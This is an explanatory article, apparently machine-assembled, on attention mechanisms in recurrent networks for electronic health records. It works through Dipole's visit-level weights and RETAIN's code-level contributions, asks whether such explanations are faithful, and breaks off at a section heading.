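# Attention in recurrent networks for health records: explaining predictions by visit and by medical feature

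## Health records, recurrent networks and what an explanation should show

An electronic health record is the dated file of diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results that a hospital, clinic or insurer keeps on a patient. Since about 2015, researchers have trained recurrent neural networks, a type of model built for sequences, to predict from these records what will happen to a patient next. These networks often predict better than older statistical models, but they don't show a doctor how they arrived at a risk of, say, 27%. Attention is a component that computes a weight for each element of a sequence, and many researchers present these weights as an explanation of the prediction. Some models weight whole visits, while others score individual diagnoses or drugs within a visit. It remains an open question whether providing the more detailed explanation makes a model less accurate, and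 whether either kind of score reflects what the network actually used.

### From a record to a sequence of vectors

A visit is one dated encounter with a health provider, recorded as a set of codes. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Healthcare via Capturing Disease Progression through Time* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) stresses that the codes within a visit have no order. Diagnosis codes usually come from the International Classification of Diseases, whose ninth edition (ICD-9) uses 250 for diabetes and 401 for hypertension. Procedures and drugs have their own code systems. To turn a visit into numbers, researchers put every code in the dataset in a fixed order, then write 1 for each code present in the visit and 0 for each code absent.

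This example uses a made-up patient and a vocabulary of only five codes, in this order: hypertension, diabetes, skin disorder, cardiac dysrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat), and anticoagulant (a drug against blood clots).

| Visit | Date | Codes | Vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 January | hypertension | [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] |
| 2 | 4 June | hypertension, diabetes | [1, 1, 0, 0, 0] |
| 3 | 20 November | skin disorder, dysrhythmia, anticoagulant | [0, 0, 1, 1, 1] |

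Each of the five positions is a feature. If the data are laboratory values instead of codes, the position holds the measurement.

Real vocabularies are far longer. *Doctor AI* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2015), one of the first recurrent models for this kind of data, had input vectors of almost 40,000 positions. ICD-9 alone splits pulmonary tuberculosis into 70 subcategories, so researchers commonly merge codes into groups. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) reduced about 14,000 diagnosis codes to 283 groups. Merging limits any later explanation, since a prediction based on the input "heart valve disease" cannot be explained in terms of a particular valve. Merging records over time also limits explanations. *Dipole* (Ma, You and colleagues, 2017) combined all of a patient's insurance claims from one week into a single visit. However, 88 of the 98 studies reviewed in *Deep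 Learning for Temporal Data Representation in Electronic Health Records* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) used encounters as time steps, while the others used fixed windows such as an hour, a day or a month.

A vector of 40,000 positions with three or four ones in it is an awkward input, so the first layer of the network replaces each code with an embedding, a short list of numbers learned in training. In the simplest version, the embedding of a visit is the sum of the embeddings of its codes. If hypertension has the embedding (0.3, 0.1) and diabetes (0.2, 0.4), visit 2 becomes (0.5, 0.5). Codes that appear alongside similar codes can get similar embeddings. Choi and colleagues trained embeddings for Doctor AI on which codes appear near each other in patients' records. The embeddings of hypertension, obesity and high blood lipids were close together, and away from those of pneumonia and bronchitis.

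### What the models predict, and from which data

Three prediction tasks are common. In next-visit prediction, the model ranks all codes or code categories by how likely they are to appear at the patient's next visit. In disease-onset prediction, it gives one probability, such as the probability that a primary care patient will be diagnosed with heart failure. RETAIN used the codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis date for this task. The third task is predicting mortality, typically death in hospital.

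The data come from three kinds of source, each with different gaps. Provider records cover one health system. RETAIN's came from Sutter Health in California, with 263,683 patients and about 54 visits each, but as Bai and colleagues point out, such a dataset probably lacks many visits to other providers. Insurance claims follow patients across providers, but they exist mainly for billing and hold little beyond codes. Ma and colleagues used claims from Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, with about seven visits per patient. The third source is MIMIC, public data from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The older version, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016), covers over forty thousand critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers emergency and intensive-care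 patients from 2008 to 2022, with 546,028 hospitalizations for 223,452 people. That is about 2.4 each, so a sequence of hospital stays in MIMIC is very short compared with a Sutter patient's history. To protect privacy, MIMIC's curators shifted all of a patient's dates by one random offset, which preserves the time between that patient's visits.

Researchers also use different measures of success. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits yes-or-no outcomes. For heart failure, it is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who developed the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. When the outcome is rare, a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*,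 Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent model on MIMIC-IV to predict diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Its AUC was 0.86, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of flagged patients who really have the condition, was only 0.08.

The usual measure for next-visit prediction is recall@k, the number of true codes among the model's top k guesses divided by the total number of true codes. Dipole reports accuracy@k, which divides by k instead when k is the smaller number. If the next visit has eight codes and four of them are among the top five guesses, recall@5 is 4/8, or 0.50, while accuracy@5 is 4/5, or 0.80. Figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. They also need a baseline, because much of a patient's next visit repeats earlier ones. In the Doctor AI experiments, listing the ten most frequent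 diagnoses in the patient's own past gave a recall@10 of 57%, against 64% for the best network.

### How a recurrent network processes the visits

A recurrent network processes the visits one at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, after each one. For the made-up patient, it starts with a vector of zeros and combines it with visit 1 to get $h_1$, then $h_1$ with visit 2 to get $h_2$, and $h_2$ with visit 3 to get $h_3$. The prediction comes from $h_3$, or from all three states together.

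The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a common recipe for the update. At visit $i$ it computes two vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, the reset gate $r_i$ and the update gate $z_i$, from the current visit and the previous state. It then computes a candidate state $\tilde h_i$ from the current visit and as much of the previous state as the reset gate lets through. The new state is a blend, position by position:

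$$h_i = z_i \circ h_{i-1} + (1 - z_i) \circ \tilde h_i$$

If the update gate is 0.9, the old value 0.6 and the candidate −0.2, the new value is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.52, so this position has hardly changed. Training sets the weights that control the gates, and so determines what the network keeps from one visit to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the most common architecture in the review by Xie and colleagues, works on the same principle but has a separate memory vector and one more gate.

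A bidirectional network runs two such chains, one from the first visit to the last and one from the last to the first, and joins the two states for each visit into one longer vector. At prediction time the backward chain starts from the latest visit on record, so it uses no future data.

This makes the hidden state hard to interpret. Each position in $h_3$ depends on every code in all three visits, through gates whose values also depend on those codes, so no single position stands for hypertension. Doctor AI's hidden state had 2,000 positions. In a bidirectional network, even $h_1$, nominally the state for the January visit, contains information from June and November. Recurrent models are now used alongside transformers, which use attention throughout and have no recurrence, and hybrids of the two. The particular difficulty for attention in recurrent networks is that the hidden vector mixes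 information from different visits.

### Attention, with numbers

Attention came to health records from machine translation, where it lets a network draw on different words of the source sentence for each word of the translation. Applied to visits, it has three steps. A small learned function gives each hidden state $h_i$ a score $e_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_i$. The network then adds up the states, each multiplied by its weight, to get the context vector $c$:

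$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

If the three visits have scores 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, their exponentials are 1.65, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 11.76, so the weights are 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. If each hidden state has only two numbers, say (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.1), the context vector is about (0.71, 0.14). A last layer multiplies these two numbers by learned weights, here 1.5 and −0.5, and adds the products to a constant, here −2. The result, about −1.0, is the logit, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 27%.

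Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one. Because a weight can't be negative, a value of 0.63 doesn't show whether the November visit raised or lowered the predicted risk. Weights are also hard to compare across patients, since a patient's only visit gets a weight of 1 whatever happened there, while a patient with twenty visits has an average weight of 0.05. The November weight applies to $h_3$, which already includes information from January and June, so it doesn't measure the November visit alone.

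### Explaining by visit and explaining by feature

An explanation's granularity is the size of the unit it scores. A visit-level explanation gives one number per visit, such as the three weights above, while a feature-level explanation gives one number per code in each visit. *AdaCare* (2019), which introduces another model for health records, classifies earlier work this way and places most attention models in the visit-level group.

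Suppose a second model also gives the made-up patient a logit of −1.0, but its structure lets its developers split that logit exactly into a constant of −2.0 and a signed contribution from each code.

| Visit | Attention weight (first model) | Contributions of codes (second model) | Sum for the visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.14 | hypertension +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.23 | hypertension +0.1, diabetes +0.2 | +0.3 |
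| 3 | 0.63 | skin disorder 0.0, dysrhythmia +0.9, anticoagulant −0.3 | +0.6 |

Both explanations identify the November visit as important. A doctor will then want to know whether the score came from the irregular heartbeat, which is a sensible reason to expect heart failure, or the skin disorder, which is not. Only the code scores show this. The visit total would still be +0.6 if the skin disorder had contributed all of it, and the doctor would then have good reason to distrust the prediction. Code scores add up to a visit score, which is how *RetainVis* (2018), a visual tool built on RETAIN, computes its visit-level view, but nobody can recover them from the total. The difference between the two explanations disappears when a visit has only one code and grows as visits contain more. In Dipole's Medicaid data, the average visit had 5.6 codes and the fullest had 99.

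Similarly, the −0.3 for the anticoagulant shows that the code lowered this model's score, but not whether the drug protects this patient's heart.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can make medical sense and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. For the made-up patient, an explanation that highlights the dysrhythmia is plausible. But suppose the network's output depended on the skin disorder, perhaps because the clinic that records skin disorders in the training data also treats the oldest patients. The same explanation would then be unfaithful, and it would hide a fault the doctor needs to know about. A faithful explanation would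 highlight the skin disorder, which would look odd but help the doctor notice the fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges therefore cannot test faithfulness, because if they knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached them. They also argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified with the same tests as any other explanation, which matters for every model with built-in attention. They do not expect any method to pass perfectly, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness, by model, task and type of input.

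The distinction is now used in medicine, for example in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026). Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. They cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results can vary by task and model. For clinical models, Fan and colleagues require at least that the features an explanation picks out demonstrably affect the output, which can be tested.

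### The supposed price of interpretability

When attention models for health records appeared, the common belief was that developers had to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, still describe this as the conventional view. The interpretable models were decision trees, comparisons with similar patients, and regressions with one coefficient per risk factor. These typically use totals over the whole record, so they lose the order of events. In the RETAIN experiments on heart failure, logistic regression on code counts reached an AUC of 0.79 and a plain recurrent network reached 0.87, so choosing the interpretable model appeared to mean giving up 0.08 in AUC.

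The attention models were designed to make predictions explainable without losing accuracy. Dipole puts weights on whole visits, RETAIN traces the logit back to single codes, and Timeline, the model of Bai and colleagues, weights each code by what it is and how long ago it was recorded. Their developers reported that all three matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary recurrent networks on their main tasks. However, *AdaCare*, by other researchers, credits RETAIN with interpretability at the level of features but describes its predictive performance as limited.

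## Weights on visits: Dipole

Dipole uses a patient's visits 1 to $t$ to predict the categories of the codes a provider will record at visit $t+1$, rather than the exact codes. For example, the removal of damaged nail tissue counts as a surgical procedure on the nails. Ma and colleagues trained it on the Medicaid claims mentioned earlier and on claims from 22,820 patients with diabetes, who averaged about 20 visits each. The diabetes claims contain 7,399 codes in 422 categories. To explain a prediction, Dipole provides one attention weight for each hidden state before the latest one, and its developers interpret these weights as the importance of visits.

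### From visits to a prediction

The calculation starts with an embedding of each visit:

$$v_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_v x_i + b_c)$$

Each column of the matrix $W_v$ is the embedding of one code, and the product adds up the embeddings of the codes present in the visit. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. If one code has the column (0.3, −0.5), another has (0.2, 0.1) and the constant $b_c$ is zero, a visit with only these two codes gives (0.5, −0.4), which ReLU turns into (0.5, 0). Dipole's embeddings have 256 positions instead of two.

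A bidirectional GRU runs over these embeddings. Each direction produces 256 numbers per visit, so the joined hidden state $h_i$ has 512. Ma and colleagues chose two directions because an ordinary recurrent network loses information about early visits when the record is long. In training, they start the backward chain at the patient's last visit. If their code follows this description literally, the state for visit $t$ already contains information from visit $t+1$, which the network is supposed to predict. At test time they supply only past visits, so the states contain less information than in training.

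Dipole then applies attention as in the previous section, starting from a score $e_{ti}$ for each earlier state:

$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \alpha_{ti} h_i$$

The sum stops at $t-1$. The latest state $h_t$ bypasses the attention step and joins the context vector afterwards:

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_c[c_t; h_t]), \qquad \hat y_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_s \tilde h_t + b_s)$$

The semicolon means that the two vectors are joined end to end, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The final softmax gives every category a score, and the scores sum to one. A visit in the diabetes data has nearly five categories on average, so even a perfect model could give each of them only about 0.2. The scores therefore rank the categories rather than give the probability that each one will appear.

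### Three ways to score an earlier visit

Ma and colleagues tried three formulas for the score $e_{ti}$, which give three versions of Dipole.

| Version | Score | What it can compare | Learned numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location-based | $w^\top h_i + b$ | nothing: each earlier state gets a score on its own | 513 |
| General | $h_t^\top W h_i$ | each position of the latest state with each position of the earlier one | 262,144 |
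| Concatenation-based | $u^\top \tanh(W[h_t; h_i])$ | the latest and the earlier state, through a small network | 131,200 |

The made-up patient from the previous section shows how the location-based and general scores differ. The states for January, June and November were (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.1). In Dipole, November is the latest visit, so only January and June get weights. With $w = (1, 2)$ and $b = 0$, the location-based scores are 1.8 for January and 1.3 for June, which give weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If $W$ is the identity matrix, the general score is the dot product of each earlier state with the November state. The scores are then 0.10 for January and 0.41 for June, which give weights of 0.42 and 0.58. If only the November state changed, to (−0.1, 0.9), the general weights would become 0.60 for January and 0.40 for June, while the location-based weights would stay the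 same.

That last condition rarely holds in Dipole, though, because its network is bidirectional. A change to the November visit also changes the January and June states, and through them the location-based weights.

The concatenation-based score compares $h_t$ with $h_i$ only because of the tanh. Without it, the score would be one term for $h_t$ plus another for $h_i$. The $h_t$ term would be the same for every earlier visit, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax weights. The formula would then reduce to the location-based one. For the same reason, the constant $b$ in the location-based score has no effect on the weights.

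All three names come from machine translation, as does the layer that joins $c_t$ to $h_t$. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, used the general and concatenation-based scores to compare a word of the source sentence with the current state of the translation. Their location-based score uses only the current state of the translation to assign weights to positions in the source sentence, regardless of the words there, whereas Dipole's uses only the earlier visit.

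### The published patient

Ma and colleagues show the concatenation-based version's weights for five patients from the diabetes data and discuss one patient in detail. This patient has five recorded visits, and the task is to predict the sixth. The weights on $h_1$ to $h_4$ are 0.2386, 0.0824, 0.3028 and 0.3762. Ma and colleagues assign these weights to visits 2 to 5, as their chart's legend shows, rather than to visits 1 to 4, as the subscripts suggest.

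| Visit | Diagnoses | Weight, as Ma and colleagues read it | Weight, matched by position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | digestive symptoms, hypertension, respiratory and chest symptoms, screening | none | 0.2386 |
| 2 | hypertension | 0.2386 | 0.0824 |
| 3 | disorder of blood lipids, low blood pressure | 0.0824 | 0.3028 |
| 4 | hypertension, isolation or other preventive measures | 0.3028 | 0.3762 |
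| 5 | diabetes | 0.3762 | none |
| 6 (to predict) | hypertensive heart disease, diabetes | | |

If the weights are shifted, they make good medical sense. The two visits with the largest weights contain hypertension and diabetes between them, and the sixth visit brings hypertensive heart disease and diabetes. Visit 3, which has low blood pressure, has the smallest weight. The weights are harder to defend if they are matched to visits by position. Visit 2, which has only hypertension, then has the smallest weight, visit 3 has the second largest, and the only one of the first five visits with diabetes has no weight.

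The argument for the shift is that Dipole learns by predicting the next visit at every step. After visit 4, it predicts visit 5 from $h_4$, so Ma and colleagues regard $h_4$ as an estimate of visit 5. A large weight on $h_4$ would mean that visit 5 is probably relevant to the current prediction.

This is a reason to expect some information about visit 5 in $h_4$, but it doesn't justify replacing one visit with the other. The forward half of $h_4$ is a function of visits 1 to 4. It may help to forecast visit 5, but the forecast can be wrong, and the forward half would be the same if visit 5 had been for a broken leg. Training only requires a good prediction from $h_4$ and the context vector together, so $h_4$ doesn't have to resemble visit 5. The backward half does depend on the actual visit 5, but also on visit 4. For $h_1$, the backward half covers all five visits, so it isn't specific to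 visit 2.

Later papers dropped the shift. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating medical code descriptions for diagnosis prediction in healthcare*, describe location-based attention as a weighted sum over the states $h_1$ to $h_t$, and so over visits 1 to $t$, which gives the latest state a weight too. Bai and colleagues, who compared Timeline with the location-based version, say only that Dipole's weights show which visits influence the prediction most. Readers of a chart of "Dipole weights" therefore need to check which states have weights and which visits the labels refer to.

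Even with the shift, the case is weak evidence. Ma and colleagues conclude that visits 2, 4 and 5 contribute significantly, but visit 2 has slightly less than 0.25, the equal share among four weights. They list only the patient's diagnoses, although 6,415 of the 7,399 codes in the data are for procedures, so a procedure missing from the table may have driven a weight. They also did not remove a visit to see whether the prediction changed. Under one of two possible readings, the case supports the claim that the weights are plausible for this patient, but it does not test whether they are faithful.

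### The latest state has no weight

Dipole's weights show how the context vector divides among the earlier states. They don't show how much the context vector matters compared with $h_t$. Splitting $W_c$ into the part that multiplies each vector makes this visible:

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(A c_t + B h_t)$$

If training made every number in $A$ zero, the prediction would depend on $h_t$ alone. Dipole would still produce four weights that sum to one, and a chart of them would look as informative as before, but the weights would have no effect on the prediction.

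The problem also arises in less extreme cases. In the published example, the forward half of $h_5$ is computed from all five visits, so it could hold everything the model needs. Ma and colleagues also trained a version without attention, which predicts from the hidden state alone, and its accuracy was within about two percentage points of the best version on both datasets. A weight of 0.38 for one visit is 38% of the weight inside a vector whose own share of the prediction is unknown, though a doctor might read it as 38% of the reason for the prediction.

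The gap is largest for patients with short records. Ma and colleagues included Medicaid patients with as few as two visits. When a patient has only two visits, $h_1$ is the only earlier state, so its weight is always 1.

### What a weight on a mixed state measures

Even if a weight of 0.38 captured the full importance of $h_4$, it would not measure the importance of a single visit, because $h_4$ mixes information from all five visits. Choi and colleagues raised this objection in the RETAIN paper a year before Dipole appeared. In their diagram of a standard attention model, they note that recurrence on the hidden state "hinders interpretation".

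Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, measured how much this mixing matters in bidirectional networks that classify text. Their model has no layer like Dipole's tanh between the context vector and the output. Because the attention weights sum to one, its logit is a weighted average of the logits that the individual states would give:

$$W_d \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b_d = \sum_i \alpha_i (W_d h_i + b_d)$$

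Tutek and Šnajder calculated what the model would predict if all the attention were on a single word. If each state mainly represented its own word, neutral words should give a probability near 0.5, and only a few informative words should give a confident answer. In an example from film reviews, most words instead gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. Across news articles that the model classified correctly, the average probability for a single word was 0.89. They attribute this to information leaking between states. When any state can produce the answer, a large weight on one of them doesn't show that its word was important.

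The problem was smaller on discharge summaries from MIMIC, where the task was to tell acute from chronic anemia. The average for a single word there was only 0.57. Those summaries are about 1,900 words long, compared with 31 for the news items. Dipole's sequences of 7 to 20 visits are closer in length to the news items, which suggests that leakage could be substantial. However, Tutek and Šnajder did not test visit sequences, and length may not be the only cause.

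The weights also matter less when the states are similar. For the states (0.50, 0.40) and (0.52, 0.41), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a context vector of about (0.50, 0.40), while the reverse weights give about (0.52, 0.41). Swapping the weights changes which visit the explanation ranks as more important but barely changes the input to the next layer. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), ordinary LSTM states often lie close together in a narrow cone, which helps explain why researchers could shuffle the weights of some text models with little effect on the output.

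Developers can reduce both problems by changing the training. Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty for the distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its word. On the news articles, the average for a single word fell from 0.89 to 0.62, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 95.9 to 95.0. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) instead penalizes similarity between hidden states. Apart from standard measures against overfitting, Dipole's training objective rewards only correct predictions, so nothing in it keeps $h_i$ close to visit $i$.

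Another option is to leave the network as it is and separate the visits' contributions afterwards. AlSaad, Malluhi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting patient-Specific risk prediction using contextual decomposition of BiLSTMs*, did this for a bidirectional network without attention that predicted which of 11,071 young children with respiratory symptoms would have asthma at school age. Their method splits every quantity in the network into a part that comes only from a chosen visit and a part that comes from everything else, and follows both parts to the output. This gives a score for how much that visit, or a group of visits, contributes to the prediction of a particular outcome.

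To check the method, AlSaad and colleagues planted an extra visit with an invented code in children's records. When they added it to the records of every child who later had asthma and no others, it always received the highest score of all visits. When they added it equally often to both groups, so that it carried no information, it never received the highest score. Ma and colleagues' case study has no comparable check, because nobody knows which visits should have had large weights.

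### One set of weights for every diagnosis

Dipole computes a single set of attention weights for each prediction, and all 422 categories share it. In the published case, the same four weights accompany the predictions of diabetes and hypertensive heart disease. Readers who connect the hypertension visits with the heart disease and the diabetes visit with the diabetes are drawing on their own medical knowledge. An explanation of why the model ranked skin infections low would use the same weights.

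The weights have no sign either, so the state with weight 0.38 may have raised the score for diabetes and lowered the score for heart disease.

Dipole's design also makes it difficult to calculate a signed share for each state afterwards. In Tutek and Šnajder's model, each state's logit times its weight gives its exact share of the total. Dipole instead passes the sum through a tanh before the output layer. If two states each add 1 to some position, either alone gives tanh(1) = 0.76, but both together give tanh(2) = 0.96. A state therefore adds 0.76 if it is counted first and 0.20 if it is counted second, so there is no single correct way to divide the result between them.

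As with the made-up patient, a visit weight in the published case also does not show which code mattered, such as which of the two diagnoses at visit 4. Visits in the diabetes data have 6.35 codes on average and up to 105. Choi and colleagues make the same point about RETAIN's visit weights, which alone show which visit was influential "but not why". In 2019, Ma and colleagues credited RETAIN with calculating each code's contribution and Dipole with improving accuracy.

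### What the embedding dimensions stand for

Dipole offers some information about codes through a separate analysis that does not involve attention. The visit embedding has 256 dimensions, and $W_v$ contains a number for every code on every dimension. For each of six dimensions, Ma and colleagues sorted the codes by their value, took the top ten diagnoses, and looked for a common theme. They used the general version of Dipole, so the lists describe a different trained model from the one in the case study.

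Ma and colleagues conclude that all six dimensions represent complications of diabetes. Some lists fit their labels better than others. On dimension 142, which they link to high blood pressure, seven of the ten codes concern blood pressure or the kidneys. Dimension 77 has six heart conditions, including dysrhythmia and angina, but also a hernia and gastrointestinal bleeding. They describe dimension 10 as eye complications and Alzheimer's disease, and four of its codes are glaucoma, cataract, blindness and dementia. The other six include a broken foot, psoriasis and rheumatoid arthritis. Because diabetes can affect the eyes, nerves, heart, kidneys, skin and mental health, a list drawn from patients with diabetes can easily look like a list of complications. They selected the six dimensions and don't report how many of the other 250 have a recognizable theme.

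The method comes from Med2Vec, an earlier model that learns embeddings of codes and visits without a recurrent network. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-layer Representation Learning for Medical Concepts*, wanted each dimension to work as a disease group, so part of their training used a version of the code matrix with all negative values set to zero. Dipole has no such training step. Ma and colleagues set the negative values to zero only when they interpret the matrix, and the network still uses them. A code with −0.8 on dimension 77 can cancel another code's +0.8 in the same visit, but a list of the ten highest values won't show the negative value.

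The lists are also the same for every patient, since $W_v$ doesn't change after training. They may help a researcher check the model as a whole, for example by showing that it has grouped heart conditions together, but a doctor can't use them to find out whether dysrhythmia affected a particular patient's prediction. Combining the lists with the attention weights doesn't identify the codes that mattered in a visit, because the weights apply to the 512 numbers of a hidden state and the lists describe the 256 numbers of an embedding. The GRU computes the hidden state by mixing the embedding's dimensions with one another and with those of other visits.

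## Contributions of single codes: RETAIN

Dipole cannot trace a prediction to a single code because the vectors it weights have already passed through a recurrent network. RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights, which it applies to plain sums of code embeddings. Anyone with the trained model can therefore split the logit exactly into one signed contribution for each code in each visit. The split is exact only for the weights computed for that record, and changing a code also changes the weights.

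### Recurrent networks that only compute weights

To make a prediction from visits 1 to $i$, RETAIN first embeds each visit $j$:

$$v_j = W_{emb}\, x_j$$

The embedding matrix works as in Dipole, except that RETAIN doesn't apply ReLU to the sum of the codes' embeddings. Two GRUs then process the embeddings, both starting at the latest visit and working back to the first. One produces a state $g_j$ for each visit, and the other a state $h_j$. From these states, RETAIN computes two kinds of weight:

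$$e_j = w_\alpha^\top g_j + b_\alpha, \qquad (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(e_1, \dots, e_i), \qquad \beta_j = \tanh(W_\beta h_j + b_\beta)$$

The weight $\alpha_j$ is a single positive number for the whole visit, and the $\alpha$ values of all visits sum to one. The weight $\beta_j$ is a vector with one number between −1 and 1 for each dimension of the embedding. The context vector and the logit are then

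$$c = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j, \qquad \text{logit} = W c + b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors position by position. In the heart-failure model of Choi and colleagues, the embeddings and both GRU states have 128 positions.

RETAIN removes two of the obstacles found in Dipole. It includes the latest visit in the weighted sum, so no state bypasses the attention step. It also applies no tanh between the context vector and the logit, so the contributions of different visits add up.

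Choi and colleagues chose the reverse order partly because doctors tend to read the most recent notes first. They also chose it so that a new visit could change the weights of all earlier ones. RETAIN can make a new prediction after every visit, and a forward network would give the first visit the same score $e_1$ and vector $\beta_1$ each time, because it processes that visit before any other. With the reverse order, a diagnosis of chest pain in March could count for little in April and for more after a diagnosis of valve disease in November.

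Both GRUs start at the latest visit, so its $\beta$ vector depends on that visit alone. Earlier visits can change its $\alpha$, which scales all the visit's contributions up or down together, but they cannot change a contribution's sign or its size relative to the others in the visit. If a dysrhythmia contributes +0.9 and an anticoagulant −0.3 at the latest visit, their ratio would be the same for a patient with ten years of heart disease and for one with no history.

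The reverse order may not matter for every task. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi, 2020) adapted RETAIN to forecast the blood glucose of people with diabetes 30 minutes ahead, and found no benefit from running the networks backward. However, each forecast uses a new three-hour window of readings, so the weight of a reading can change from one forecast to the next whichever way the networks run. The result is therefore weak evidence about records of visits that keep growing.

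### Why β is not a weight on codes

Choi and colleagues call $\beta$ "variable-level attention". Each $\beta_j$ has 128 numbers, and each number multiplies one dimension of the embedding. The numbers aren't weights for individual codes, because the heart-failure data have 615 groups of codes and most codes have a value on every dimension.

Suppose codes B and C have the embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 1), so a visit with both has the embedding (1, 2). If the visit's $\beta$ is (0.9, 0.5), the 0.5 applies to the second dimension, which B and C share. Lowering it to zero would remove all of B and part of C. RETAIN has no separate attention weight for B that could be lowered instead.

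Two codes with the same embedding therefore always get the same contribution when they appear in the same visit, whatever $\beta$ is. This may be harmless for two nearly interchangeable diagnoses, but if training has given a cause and its usual treatment similar embeddings, their contributions will be hard to tell apart. A chart of $\beta$ values would not help, because a doctor cannot know what each dimension stands for.

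### Splitting the logit

To get from dimensions to codes, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a visit's embedding is a sum. If $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column for code $k$, and $x_{jk}$ is 1 when visit $j$ contains that code and 0 otherwise, then

$$v_j = \sum_k x_{jk}\, W_{emb}[:,k]$$

Inserting this into the formula for the logit gives

$$\text{logit} = b + W\sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot \sum_k x_{jk}\, W_{emb}[:,k]$$

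Multiplying a sum by $\beta_j$, $\alpha_j$ or $W$ is the same as multiplying each of its terms, so all three can move inside the inner sum:

$$\text{logit} = b + \sum_j \sum_k \omega_{jk}, \qquad \omega_{jk} = \alpha_j\, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{jk}$$

The number $\omega_{jk}$ is the contribution of code $k$ in visit $j$. The contributions and the constant $b$ always add up to the logit.

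Suppose a patient's first visit has code A and the second has codes B and C. The visit weights $\alpha$ are 0.2 and 0.8, with $\beta_1 = (0.5, -0.5)$ and $\beta_2 = (0.9, 0.5)$. The output weights are $W = (2, 1)$ and the constant is −2.

| Visit | Code | β times embedding | Multiplied by W | Multiplied by α: contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.40 |
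| 2 | C | (0.9, 0.5) | 2.3 | 1.84 |

The contributions sum to 2.44, so the logit is 2.44 − 2 = 0.44 and the probability is 61%. The context vector, (0.82, 0.80), gives the same logit: 2 × 0.82 + 0.80 − 2 = 0.44.

A code's contribution can vary between patients and visits. With the $\beta_1$ above, code B would have contributed 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1 in the first visit, but it contributes +0.4 in the second. In a logistic regression on code counts, B would instead have the same coefficient for all patients and dates.

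Contributions also depend on which input value is represented by zero. An absent code contributes zero, so the explanation never lists "no hypertension" as a reason for a low risk. For measurements, the formula multiplies the coefficient by the value. De Bois and colleagues rescaled their inputs to an average of zero, as is common, so an average glucose reading contributes zero, however heavily the model relies on glucose.

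When RETAIN predicts several diagnoses at once, $W$ has a row for each diagnosis, so each gets its own set of contributions, unlike in Dipole. With a softmax output, however, a positive contribution doesn't guarantee a higher probability. If a code adds 0.5 to the score of every diagnosis, the probabilities don't change.

The exact split requires every step from the codes to the logit to be linear once the weights are known. Choi and colleagues suggest that developers could replace the linear embedding with a multilayer perceptron, a small network with a nonlinear function between its layers, and keep the model interpretable. But the embedding of a visit would no longer be the sum of its codes' embeddings, so the formula for $\omega$ would not apply. Changes after the context vector can cause the same problem. *RASPER* (2026), a system that predicts outcomes from records and summaries of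 clinical notes, uses RETAIN to turn a patient's codes into a vector for a larger model. The formula can still split that vector by code, but it gives shares of the final prediction only if all the later layers are linear.

### Contributions hold the attention fixed

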